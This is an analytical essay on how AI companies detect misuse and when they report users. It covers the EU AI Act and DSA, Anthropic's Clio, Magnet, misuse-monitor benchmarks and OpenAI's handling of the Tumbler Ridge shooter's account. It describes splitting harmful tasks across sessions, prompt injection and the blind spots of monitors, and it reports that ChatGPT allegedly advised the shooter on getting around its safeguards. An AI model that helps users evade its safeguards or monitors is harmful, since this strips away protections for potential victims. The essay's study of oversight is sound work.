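The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A separate ban on "social scoring" covers scores that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. Under the guidelines, companies may check customers for fraud if they use relevant data, such as past transactions, and respond proportionately. But one of the guidelines' examples of banned social scoring resembles the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In it, a tax authority uses low income and dual nationality to sort parents into categories such as "deliberate intent", then stops their benefits.

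The translator's suspension probably falls outside both bans. The provider was protecting its own service, it used data from that service, and a suspension may be a proportionate response to a real breach of its rules. The guidelines mention profiling of users by online platforms for safety as an acceptable practice, if the consequences are proportionate.

Her case would be much less clear if the score estimated her chance of poisoning somebody and the provider used it to choose whom to report to the police. The system's purpose would then be to predict a specific crime. The provider could argue that it relied on what she wrote and that a person read the messages first. But a question about toxicity is weak evidence of a crime. A written plan with a victim and a date would be much closer to the facts the exception requires. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Future of Privacy Forum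 noted that a year after the ban took effect, regulators had announced no enforcement action under it or the Act's other prohibitions.

A company that scores users mainly to help the police may also struggle to justify doing so under the GDPR. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI more than €30 million. Clearview had argued that its database served the interests of overwhelmed police forces, but the authority held that fighting crime was not a legitimate interest the company could rely on.

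### The Digital Services Act and AI assistants

The rules that most closely match the translator's complaint are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services that handle other people's information. The duties it imposes depend on the type of service.

| Type of service | Duties most relevant to a suspended user |
|---|---|
| Hosting service, which stores information at a user's request | Give reasons for suspending an account, and notify the authorities of suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety |
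| Online platform, a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public | The hosting duties, plus a complaints system in which software alone can't make the decision |
| Very large online search engine, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to society, undergo audits and give researchers access to data |

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualified because it can answer users' queries, including by searching the web. The extra duties start in January 2027, but they won't include giving suspended users reasons or an appeal, because the Digital Services Act places those duties on hosting services and platforms.

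The designation also leaves it unclear whether ordinary chats are covered. It is based on the 159.1 million European users of ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If so, the Commission could question OpenAI about how it handles misuse across the whole service, but that wouldn't restore an individual user's account.

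The translator would therefore have to show that her assistant is a hosting service. Her case is helped by the fact that it stores her chats and files so that she can return to them. The provider can reply that storage is incidental to generating answers, and that the model wrote much of what is stored. If the assistant does count as a hosting service, the provider must tell her which rule she broke, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how she can challenge the decision. She is less likely to have a right to use the DSA's complaints system, because her private chats don't reach the public. She would have a better argument if the service let users publish chats or custom bots, at least for that part of the service.

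Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening somebody's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. American law mostly leaves such disclosures to the company's discretion. OpenAI's own standard requires the threat to be imminent, but Article 18 doesn't. If ChatGPT's chat function counts as hosting, OpenAI may therefore have to report people under European law whom it now only bans.

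Article 18 applies only to what a company becomes aware of, and the DSA doesn't impose a general duty to monitor users. A provider could argue that a score of 0.91 doesn't make it aware of anything until somebody reads the messages. That argument would give companies a reason to leave flagged chats unread, even though a human reader is the translator's best protection against a wrongful suspension. Someone who read her questions about the pesticide would probably find no reason to call the police, especially if the safety manual was in the same chat.

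## Software that looks for AI misuse across many conversations

Evidence about a user's intent, whether innocent or harmful, can be scattered across conversations. The safety manual, for example, would help to clear the translator only if a reviewer opened the chat that contained it. Most detection software scores one message or conversation at a time, and some misuse looks harmless at that scale. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

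Some users also hide a harmful project by splitting it across separate sessions. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) found that splitting the work this way, instead of asking for everything at once, raised the average success rate of harmful requests across nine AI models from 18.7% to 37.4%. Real attackers have done the same. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that one group used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets, and that Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

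To detect misuse, an AI company may have to analyse the text of many private conversations, whereas a bank can detect a thief testing stolen card numbers by looking only at the times and amounts of the payments.

### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
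2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

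Analysts see only the descriptions and counts. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

To look for rule-breakers, Anthropic runs a different version of Clio from the one it uses for research. This version keeps the small groups and skips the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes both versions to users. The assurance that employees can't see raw conversations covers only the research version.

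In one safety run, Clio grouped many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Another run led to accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic says it doesn't act against accounts automatically based on Clio's groups.

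Clio is good at finding this sort of abuse because the offenders do the same thing over and over. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't establish what a user intends. Clio would probably miss the planners in the invented chatbot service, unless many of them wrote about similar plans in similar terms.

The main accuracy test used 19,476 invented chats whose topics the researchers already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. This shows that Clio can sort chats by topic, but not that it can tell abuse from honest use. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers not to cite the accuracy figures to support judgements about how Claude behaved or how users felt. It also says that the descriptions sometimes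 "assume the worst", partly because the instructions to the model favour recall over precision. Ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a group containing the translator's chats could easily get a title about poisoning people.

### Tests of Clio's privacy

In the original test on 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private data. For a pilot in 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify anyone from the descriptions it was about to publish. They identified no one, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

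Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, got a much worse result from a copy of Clio they ran themselves. They planted chats in the data and used a few known facts about the target to recover the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted. When they named an illness, they were almost always right. The attack worked on fewer chats as the total number of chats grew.

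Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was collecting conversations or what question it was meant to answer, and few planted chats would end up in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers who now design studies, or people who know them, could know some of this. The Imperial team worked only from published descriptions, so its result doesn't settle the dispute.

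Both tests examined the research version. The safety version is meant to lead investigators to individual users, so those users' privacy depends on who is allowed to look and why.

### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic's hierarchical summaries usually examine one account closely, whereas Clio looks for patterns across many. A model first condenses each exchange into a short summary of what the user apparently wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single request, so a model can use them to write a report on the user's overall activity, citing the exchanges that best illustrate it. The report should make a click farm obvious even if no single exchange revealed it. The model also assigns a level of harm, which helps determine whether a person reviews the case.

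Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original exchanges and rated 96% of the summaries as accurate enough for judging harm and 98% as complete enough. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though nobody had told it to look for them.

Those percentages describe summaries of single exchanges, and a report built from accurate summaries can still misjudge a person. The first summary has to state the user's intent, so a guess made at that stage is treated as evidence at the next. Similarly, at American airports, the suspicion points passengers received in the queue carried over into the interview. Anthropic's reviewers partly guarded against this by reading a random sample of the user's exchanges as well as the ones the report cited. But they did so only if they agreed that the report looked bad, so this check couldn't show how many offenders the software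 had cleared. Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the verdicts on users, but published neither figure.

Both tools have contributed to bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients, and a user collecting leaked passwords for security cameras. Some of the user's techniques also had legitimate uses, and Anthropic relied on the full context of the activity to conclude that the user aimed to break into cameras. These cases show that looking across conversations can expose serious abuse, but they don't show how many innocent accounts staff had to examine.

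### Detection from volume and timing alone

A company could avoid reading chats by using only metadata, meaning facts about a request other than its text, such as when it arrived, how long it was and which model answered it. Dewan, a developer, proposes on the project page for *The Origin* using metadata to catch people who copy an AI model by collecting its answers in bulk. The signs include thousands of one-question conversations, short questions with very long answers, and mechanical timing. Metadata suits this problem because copying a model takes many questions, none of which is objectionable on its own. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) similarly reports that combining activity data over several time scales worked far better than fixed rules at finding abuse of a security product.

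Metadata is much less useful for detection when the harm lies in what the messages contain. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors on recorded sessions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and file search. Attackers had tampered with some of the sessions. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random attacked session above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that used metadata, such as which tools the agent called and how long the replies were, scored about 0.64. Detectors that used the text scored above 0.89.

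Zavrak attributes this to the attacks changing the content of the messages but not their outward pattern. These were attacks on agents rather than misuse by their users, but the same reasoning applies to misuse. For example, someone planning a surprise party and someone planning an assault may both ask ten questions in an evening about one person's movements.

The study also found that a flawed test can make a weak detector look strong. The metadata score rose to 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, because the detector had learned to recognise the tasks. A company could make this mistake by testing a detector on the same customers it was trained on.

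Metadata can also reveal private information. Many services use a router to send each request to the model best suited to it, so the choice of model reveals something about the request. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) examines how routing metadata can reveal sensitive topics. In at least six of the eleven systems it covers, the operator can log the time, the model and the caller without keeping any text.

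### Recording what a user has obtained

Magnet reads only the AI's side of a conversation. Isak and Dressman argue that a stated purpose is easy to fake, since anybody can claim to be a student doing research. The AI's output is harder to disguise. Magnet therefore records what a user has become able to do, whatever reason the user gave.

This replaces a question about purpose with one about a completed act, which anyone with the log can check.

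Experts first write a list of capabilities for each type of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, the list includes a form that captures login details and code that sends email. After each session, a model reads the AI's replies and answers yes (1) or no (0) for every item on the list. Magnet then combines the sessions with the logical operation OR, which gives 1 if any session has a 1:

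V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Here v₁ is the row of answers for the first session, and V is the user's running total. An invented user with three sessions and a four-item list might look like this:

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The user has obtained two of the four items. If the company has set the threshold at half, Magnet flags the account and can list the items that led to the flag, which explains the decision better than a score of 0.91 alone. The harmless second session doesn't weaken the evidence, and item A counts only once even though the user got it twice.

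The running total also keeps every item forever, which is a problem for innocent people who use the service for years. Suppose an honest user has a 1% chance of obtaining each of the four items in any month, independently of the others. The chance of having at least two is about 0.06% after one month and 6.6% after a year. A web developer might innocently build a login page in March and a newsletter tool in October, but both could count towards a phishing kit.

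Ignoring the stated purpose also hurts users whose explanation is true. The translator's best defence is that she was working on a safety manual, but Magnet never reads her side of the chat. Isak and Dressman want to track intent as a separate signal, so that a company can decide how much weight to give each signal. That seems sensible for a first flag, but a reviewer deciding whether to ban somebody still needs to judge the explanation, and Magnet doesn't help with that.

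### What Magnet's test scores imply in use

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One detector judged each session separately. The other kept the 20 messages in a user's history that most resembled the listed capabilities and gave a single verdict on them. The table includes F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Magnet's precision is calculated from its F1 and recall, and the last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming half the scenarios were malicious.

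| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 3.6% |

Isak and Dressman call the test set balanced, which suggests 168 malicious scenarios and 168 harmless ones. If so, Magnet's recall of 75.0% means it caught 126 of the malicious scenarios, and its precision of 95.5% means six of its 132 flags were wrong. That is a false-positive rate of about 3.6% (6/168). The other two detectors' scores also work out to whole numbers of scenarios with this split, so the split is probably right.

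If one account in 10,000 belonged to an offender and the error rates stayed the same in real use, Magnet would flag 75 of the 100 offenders among a million accounts, along with about 35,700 innocent people. Only about 0.2% of its flags would be right.

Under the same assumptions, checking each session separately would catch about 45 offenders and flag roughly 17,900 innocent people. Switching to Magnet would therefore catch 30 more offenders and flag nearly 18,000 more innocent people. F1 obscures this increase in false flags because offenders are so common in the test set.

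Six errors are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, and the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Ordinary users might also trigger fewer flags than the test's harmless scenarios, which appear to include failed attacks. For half of the flags to be right, though, the rate would have to fall to about 0.0075%, or one innocent account in 13,000. To show a rate that low with reasonable confidence, a company would need to test about 40,000 innocent accounts and find no false flags.

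Other tests have the same weakness. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) looked for groups of accounts working together to copy a model. Colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. If there were 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar sessions from different accounts as they happen. It caught spread-out attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that read one session at a time, but this advantage shrank as they added more harmless traffic.

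The test of Magnet covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and homemade incendiary devices. Magnet tracks a single user ID, so it can't link multiple accounts belonging to the same person, and it detects only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts. Clio can find abuse that nobody expected, but only if enough people are doing it.

### Judging what the AI does

A larger test also gives some reason to look at the AI's side of a conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Oxford researchers Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations on them. In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, the user is innocent, but someone has hidden a malicious instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email (prompt injection).

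Two of the monitors read the same text with different instructions. One judged the content of the conversation, and the other judged what the agent had just done. On the measure that Zavrak used, where 0.5 is guessing, they scored as follows:

| Monitor judges | User splits up a harmful task | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| The agent's actions | 0.95 | 0.99 |

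The score was 0.52 because the harmless transcripts in the injection test contained the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent had refused to follow those instructions. A monitor that reacts to alarming words can barely distinguish the two. If a company used such a monitor's output to score accounts, it might punish a user for an email that a criminal had sent them.

Whether it is an error to flag a refused request depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect harmful acts or harmful purposes. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the underlying models, even the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The researchers count those flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But a company trying to find dangerous users might want those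 flags, since a request is evidence about the user whether or not the AI complies.

The monitors also timed their flags badly. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. When users split up their goals, the best monitor raised its first flag inside that window in only half of the transcripts. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Flagging early means interrupting people on weaker evidence, and many legitimate projects start with the same steps.

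Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it depends on how common misuse is in the test. They instead report recall with the false positive rate capped at 10%. That cap is fair for comparing monitors but far too high for scoring every user. Under it, the monitor that judged actions had 94% recall on split-up tasks. If one user in 10,000 were an offender and the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the others, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be right. The transcripts were also largely artificial, since a single AI model wrote the agents' replies and simulated their tools.

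### Which users the classifiers get wrong

An overall false positive rate can hide large gaps between groups, as it did in the Dutch welfare models. Little public evidence shows which users AI companies wrongly flag, and the most concrete comes from Anthropic. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on conversations that the company's safety classifiers had flagged, then looked for groups of conversations that a second model rated harmless.

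The classifiers often wrongly flagged people asking for help with a CV or job application. The researchers suspect that this is because CVs are full of personal details, and Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude to track people. The classifiers also wrongly flagged programmers whose questions were related to computer security, and players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons discussing their characters' combat statistics. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation.

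These results suggest that job seekers and some programmers get more than their share of false flags, at least with the classifiers Anthropic was using in 2024. They don't show whether dialect, nationality or identity makes a difference. Anthropic found that Clio stayed accurate across several languages, but that test measured how well it sorted conversations by topic. The comparison also assumed that the second model's judgments were correct. If both models wrongly flagged the same people, those flags would be counted as correct.

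Anthropic caught and banned job scammers who were asking Claude to make clumsy English read like a native speaker's. Many honest people ask for the same thing. Software trained on cases like this could learn to treat the request itself as suspicious. That would burden people writing in a second language, even if the software had no data on where they came from, much as Amsterdam's welfare model did with non-Dutch applicants.

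A company could check for this without collecting anyone's background by rewriting the same harmless requests in several dialects and languages and counting how often each version is flagged, as in the Rotterdam tests. Magnet may do better than other detectors on such a test, because it never reads the user's wording. It would probably do worse for some professions, since people who build login pages or test security collect the listed capabilities as part of their job.

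### The privacy cost of long histories

A detector can connect conversations in March and October only if the company has kept some record from March. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no AI application can be free of security failures, so operators need comprehensive logs to detect attacks and reconstruct them afterwards. Depending on the threat, it proposes logging raw prompts, retrieved documents and the output of tools. Such logs are ideal for an investigator, but they would also hold a permanent record of the translator's antidepressant, her politics and her clients' documents. An employee could misuse that record or a hacker could steal it, even if no detector ever flagged her.

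Some companies already limit how long they keep such records. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, the company stores prompts for this purpose for up to 30 days, authorised employees may assess flagged ones, and customers can ask to opt out. A short limit also helps with the problem of growing totals. If Magnet could look back only one month, the honest user in the example above would have a 0.06% chance of being flagged on any month's total, instead of a 6.6% chance by the end of a year. But an offender who waited five weeks between steps would begin each step with a total of zero.

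Restrictions on sharing also limit detection. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers models from several other companies. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores the retained inputs and outputs itself and doesn't share them with those companies. This protects customers, but it prevents a model's maker from using those records to connect a person's activity on AWS with what they do elsewhere. Clio has similar gaps, because Anthropic excludes some organisations with agreements that it will retain none of their data.

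Magnet's design suggests a compromise in which a company stores the row of ones and zeros and deletes the conversations. A list of capabilities reveals far less than a year of chats. But a user accused because of that list could not show that item A was a login page for a bakery, and a reviewer could not check whether the model had recorded it correctly. The company could instead keep only the passages that produced each 1, but it would then hold a file on every user containing just the material that looked most incriminating, without the surrounding conversation that might explain it.

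## ChatGPT and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account about eight months before she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff read her conversations and banned her, but they didn't tell the police. Since then, people have argued more about what to do once software finds such a user than about whether it can find one.

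### The sequence of events

- In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account. Staff considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), decided against it and banned the account. Van Rootselaar was 17.
- After the ban she used a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect.
- From November 2025, according to American prosecutors, she discussed preparations for an attack with a man in Washington state over Discord, a messaging service.
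- On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, six people at her former school, and then herself.
- OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. The public learned of the earlier ban about ten days after the attack.

In a statement reported in Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had flagged the shooter's account for "furtherance of violent activities" but said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes that threshold as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

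The RCMP said that OpenAI had contacted police after the shooting and that officers were reviewing electronic devices and online activity, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

Accounts of the internal debate come from journalists and from plaintiffs suing OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, relayed that some of them believed she intended real violence and urged senior leaders to act. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two reviewers considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the company's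 leaders rejected such a recommendation. No court has tested these claims.

Little is publicly known about the conversations. OpenAI tried to keep thousands of messages sealed, but in early December 2026 a federal judge ordered their release with most redactions removed. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge described a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health difficulties and allegedly asked for violent content. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

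It is still unclear how specific she was, how ChatGPT usually replied, and what she wrote on which account. A scene set in an imaginary school would justify a very different response from one set in the school she had left. The dates also matter, because messages from January 2026 could be far more alarming than anything the reviewers saw in June 2025.

### How OpenAI decides whom to report

According to OpenAI's April 2026 post on community safety, the software that flags accounts includes reasoning models, blocklists, tools that recognise known files, and classifiers, which sort text into categories. Reviewers also look at any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation.

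Investigators assess the more serious cases against structured risk criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts when a case is difficult. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Banned users can appeal.

Staff could decide that Van Rootselaar's messages justified a ban and still not call the police, because banning a user requires only evidence that they broke the rules, while reporting a user to the police requires a prediction about what they will do.

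The prediction is easiest when a user states a target, a weapon and a date. OpenAI now accepts that a user may be dangerous without discussing any of these. For example, a teenager might never mention a plan but, over several weeks, ask about past school shootings, describe hating former classmates and mention a rifle in the house. The older approach might have treated this as too vague to report. Under the flexible criteria, reviewers can report the teenager if the overall pattern worries them enough.

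The change should catch more attackers but also flag more harmless users, because each of those remarks is common among people who never hurt anyone. It also makes "imminent" harder to apply. If a user gives no date, reviewers have to infer from their state of mind whether violence may be close, and OpenAI's post doesn't list the criteria reviewers use.

O'Leary told the Canadian government that under the revised criteria OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. In the same letter, dated 26 February 2026, she wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of that work probably came before the shooting. She doesn't mention rechecking accounts that staff had banned under the old criteria. Doing so might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar before February, although it would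 also have turned up other users who had done nothing since.

### The response in Canada and the courts

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting. He was disappointed that they brought no "substantial new safety protocols", and the justice minister said the government would regulate if OpenAI didn't change. The government also reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to The Logic, a business news site. OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses to flag violence.

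Some Canadian experts were wary of a duty to report. Geist, a law professor, argued for more transparency from AI companies instead of more reporting to the police. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, head of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

Victims' families began suing OpenAI in California in April. According to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), thirty more plaintiffs joined them in September, after what British Columbia's premier described as OpenAI walking away from mediation. The province then filed its own suit. By mid-November, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting.

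A central legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games.

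The comparison with therapists is weakest on scale. A therapist knows a few dozen patients and can ask them questions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read messages from strangers whom software has picked out from hundreds of millions of users. If the plaintiffs win, damages could push AI companies towards defensive reporting, as fines have done with banks. If OpenAI wins, it will have less financial reason to report a user its reviewers consider dangerous.

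### New limits on violent chats

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced several measures that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). The company said it would begin rolling out the new safeguards within weeks.

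Ending a chat, like texting a code to a cardholder, inconveniences an innocent user so little that OpenAI can do it on much weaker evidence than a referral would need. But unlike the code, it gives the company no new information about the user, and a determined attacker can carry on elsewhere. It may even leave reviewers with less evidence, since the user might have revealed a plan later in the chat.

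ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. For example, it will not reconstruct how an attacker obtained and used weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Because the rule applies to everyone, ChatGPT does not have to infer intent, and nobody faces an accusation. But a historian gets the same answer as a would-be attacker, and so loses some useful help.

The measures include tighter limits on weapons information for teenagers, which depend on OpenAI's estimate of a user's age. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

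### What the referral count leaves out

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is about two a day, compared with the 13,000 suspicious activity reports that American financial firms file daily. OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to news reports of one case in Brazil and one in Florida.

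The two cases don't show how the other referrals turned out. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, how many concerned threats to specific people, or which countries and agencies received them. It gave no figures for earlier quarters, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria increased reporting. It also didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

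The number of accounts that staff reviewed and chose not to report is as important as the number they reported. Suppose staff reported 200 accounts and 20 belonged to people planning an attack, a precision of 10%. Suppose they also reviewed 20,000 accounts without reporting them, and one in 1,000 of those belonged to a planner. Staff would then have missed another 20 planners, half of all those they reviewed. An outsider who knew only that staff had made 200 referrals could not distinguish this process from one that missed nobody.

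OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention and how well its safeguards work. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing outcomes, bans or the number of chats it ends.

### Whether an earlier report would have prevented the attack

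British Columbia's lawsuit claims that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A lower threshold for reporting would probably have produced that call, since OpenAI now says it would report the June 2025 account. The software had already found her, so in that sense the failure was the decision not to report her. How the police would have responded is much less certain.

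The RCMP already knew Van Rootselaar. Officers had gone to her home several times over her mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and she had been hospitalized more than once under the province's mental health law. Police had also seized guns from the home within the previous two years, then returned them when their lawful owner asked.

This history makes a report from OpenAI to the police look more useful in one respect. The police knew about the guns but had not heard from OpenAI about the chats, and nothing made public shows that OpenAI knew about the guns. The chats and the guns together would have been more worrying than either alone. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the police had returned the guns about a month before the shooting. If so, a report in June could have affected that decision.

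The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon used at the school, but a court filing that Global News reported in November alleges that the force had seized and returned a gun used in the attack. Police had already responded to a fire, self-harm and other direct signs of danger, and the shooter still got hold of guns.

Most of the known planning dates from after the ban. *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) reports that in October 2026 American authorities charged a 30-year-old from Washington state in connection with the shooting. The FBI alleges that he and Van Rootselaar spoke daily in the six months before the attack, according to *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge* (The Canadian Press, 2026). In January 2026 she allegedly asked whether he would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall. He has not been convicted.

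OpenAI's reviewers may therefore have been right in June that no attack was imminent, even though she was dangerous. If police had visited her that month, they might not have found a plan either. To stop the attack eight months later, they would have needed to keep her away from guns, get her lasting treatment or continue watching her.

Investigations can take a long time even when police receive a warning. In March 2026 the RCMP arrested another British Columbia student over alleged threats that police in Louisville, Kentucky, had begun investigating in July 2025, paNOW reported. The time between the start of that investigation and the arrest was about as long as the time between Van Rootselaar's ban and the shooting.

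The employees who wanted to call the police look right in hindsight. To know whether their judgement was generally good, OpenAI would have to find out what every other user they wanted to report went on to do.

### What attackers reveal beforehand

Attackers often tell somebody about their plans, which researchers call leakage. The final report of the *Safe School Initiative* (2002), by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, covered 37 attacks at American schools. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning it. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly half of the perpetrators in its sample had revealed their plans.

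These findings support OpenAI's looser criteria, since a rule that required an explicit threat would miss many attackers. But they don't show that most people who talk about violence are dangerous, because both studies examined what attackers had said beforehand, not how many other people say similar things and never attack.

The most detailed known leak before the Tumbler Ridge shooting went to a person, a man on Discord. He allegedly tried to talk Van Rootselaar out of the attack, but he didn't tell the police and later agreed to help stream it live. In other cases, warnings do reach the police. In March 2026, police in Manitoba arrested a 14-year-old after the FBI and Interpol passed on online messages about school attacks, according to CBC News' *Manitoba teen accused of planning school attack now charged with conspiracy* (2026).

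### How many other users a lower threshold would expose

OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts resemble the one it banned in June 2025. The cost comparison from card payments shows why that number matters, but here it also has to account for the possibility that a police referral may not stop an attack, whereas a bank stops a fraudulent payment by declining it.

Let L be the harm an attack would do, C the harm of reporting an innocent user, and q the chance that a report prevents the attack. The threshold above which reporting does more good than harm becomes

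p* = C / (C + q × L)

Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless report. If reporting a would-be attacker always prevented the attack, OpenAI should report any user with at least about a 0.01% chance of attacking. If reporting prevented only one attack in ten, the threshold would be about 0.1%.

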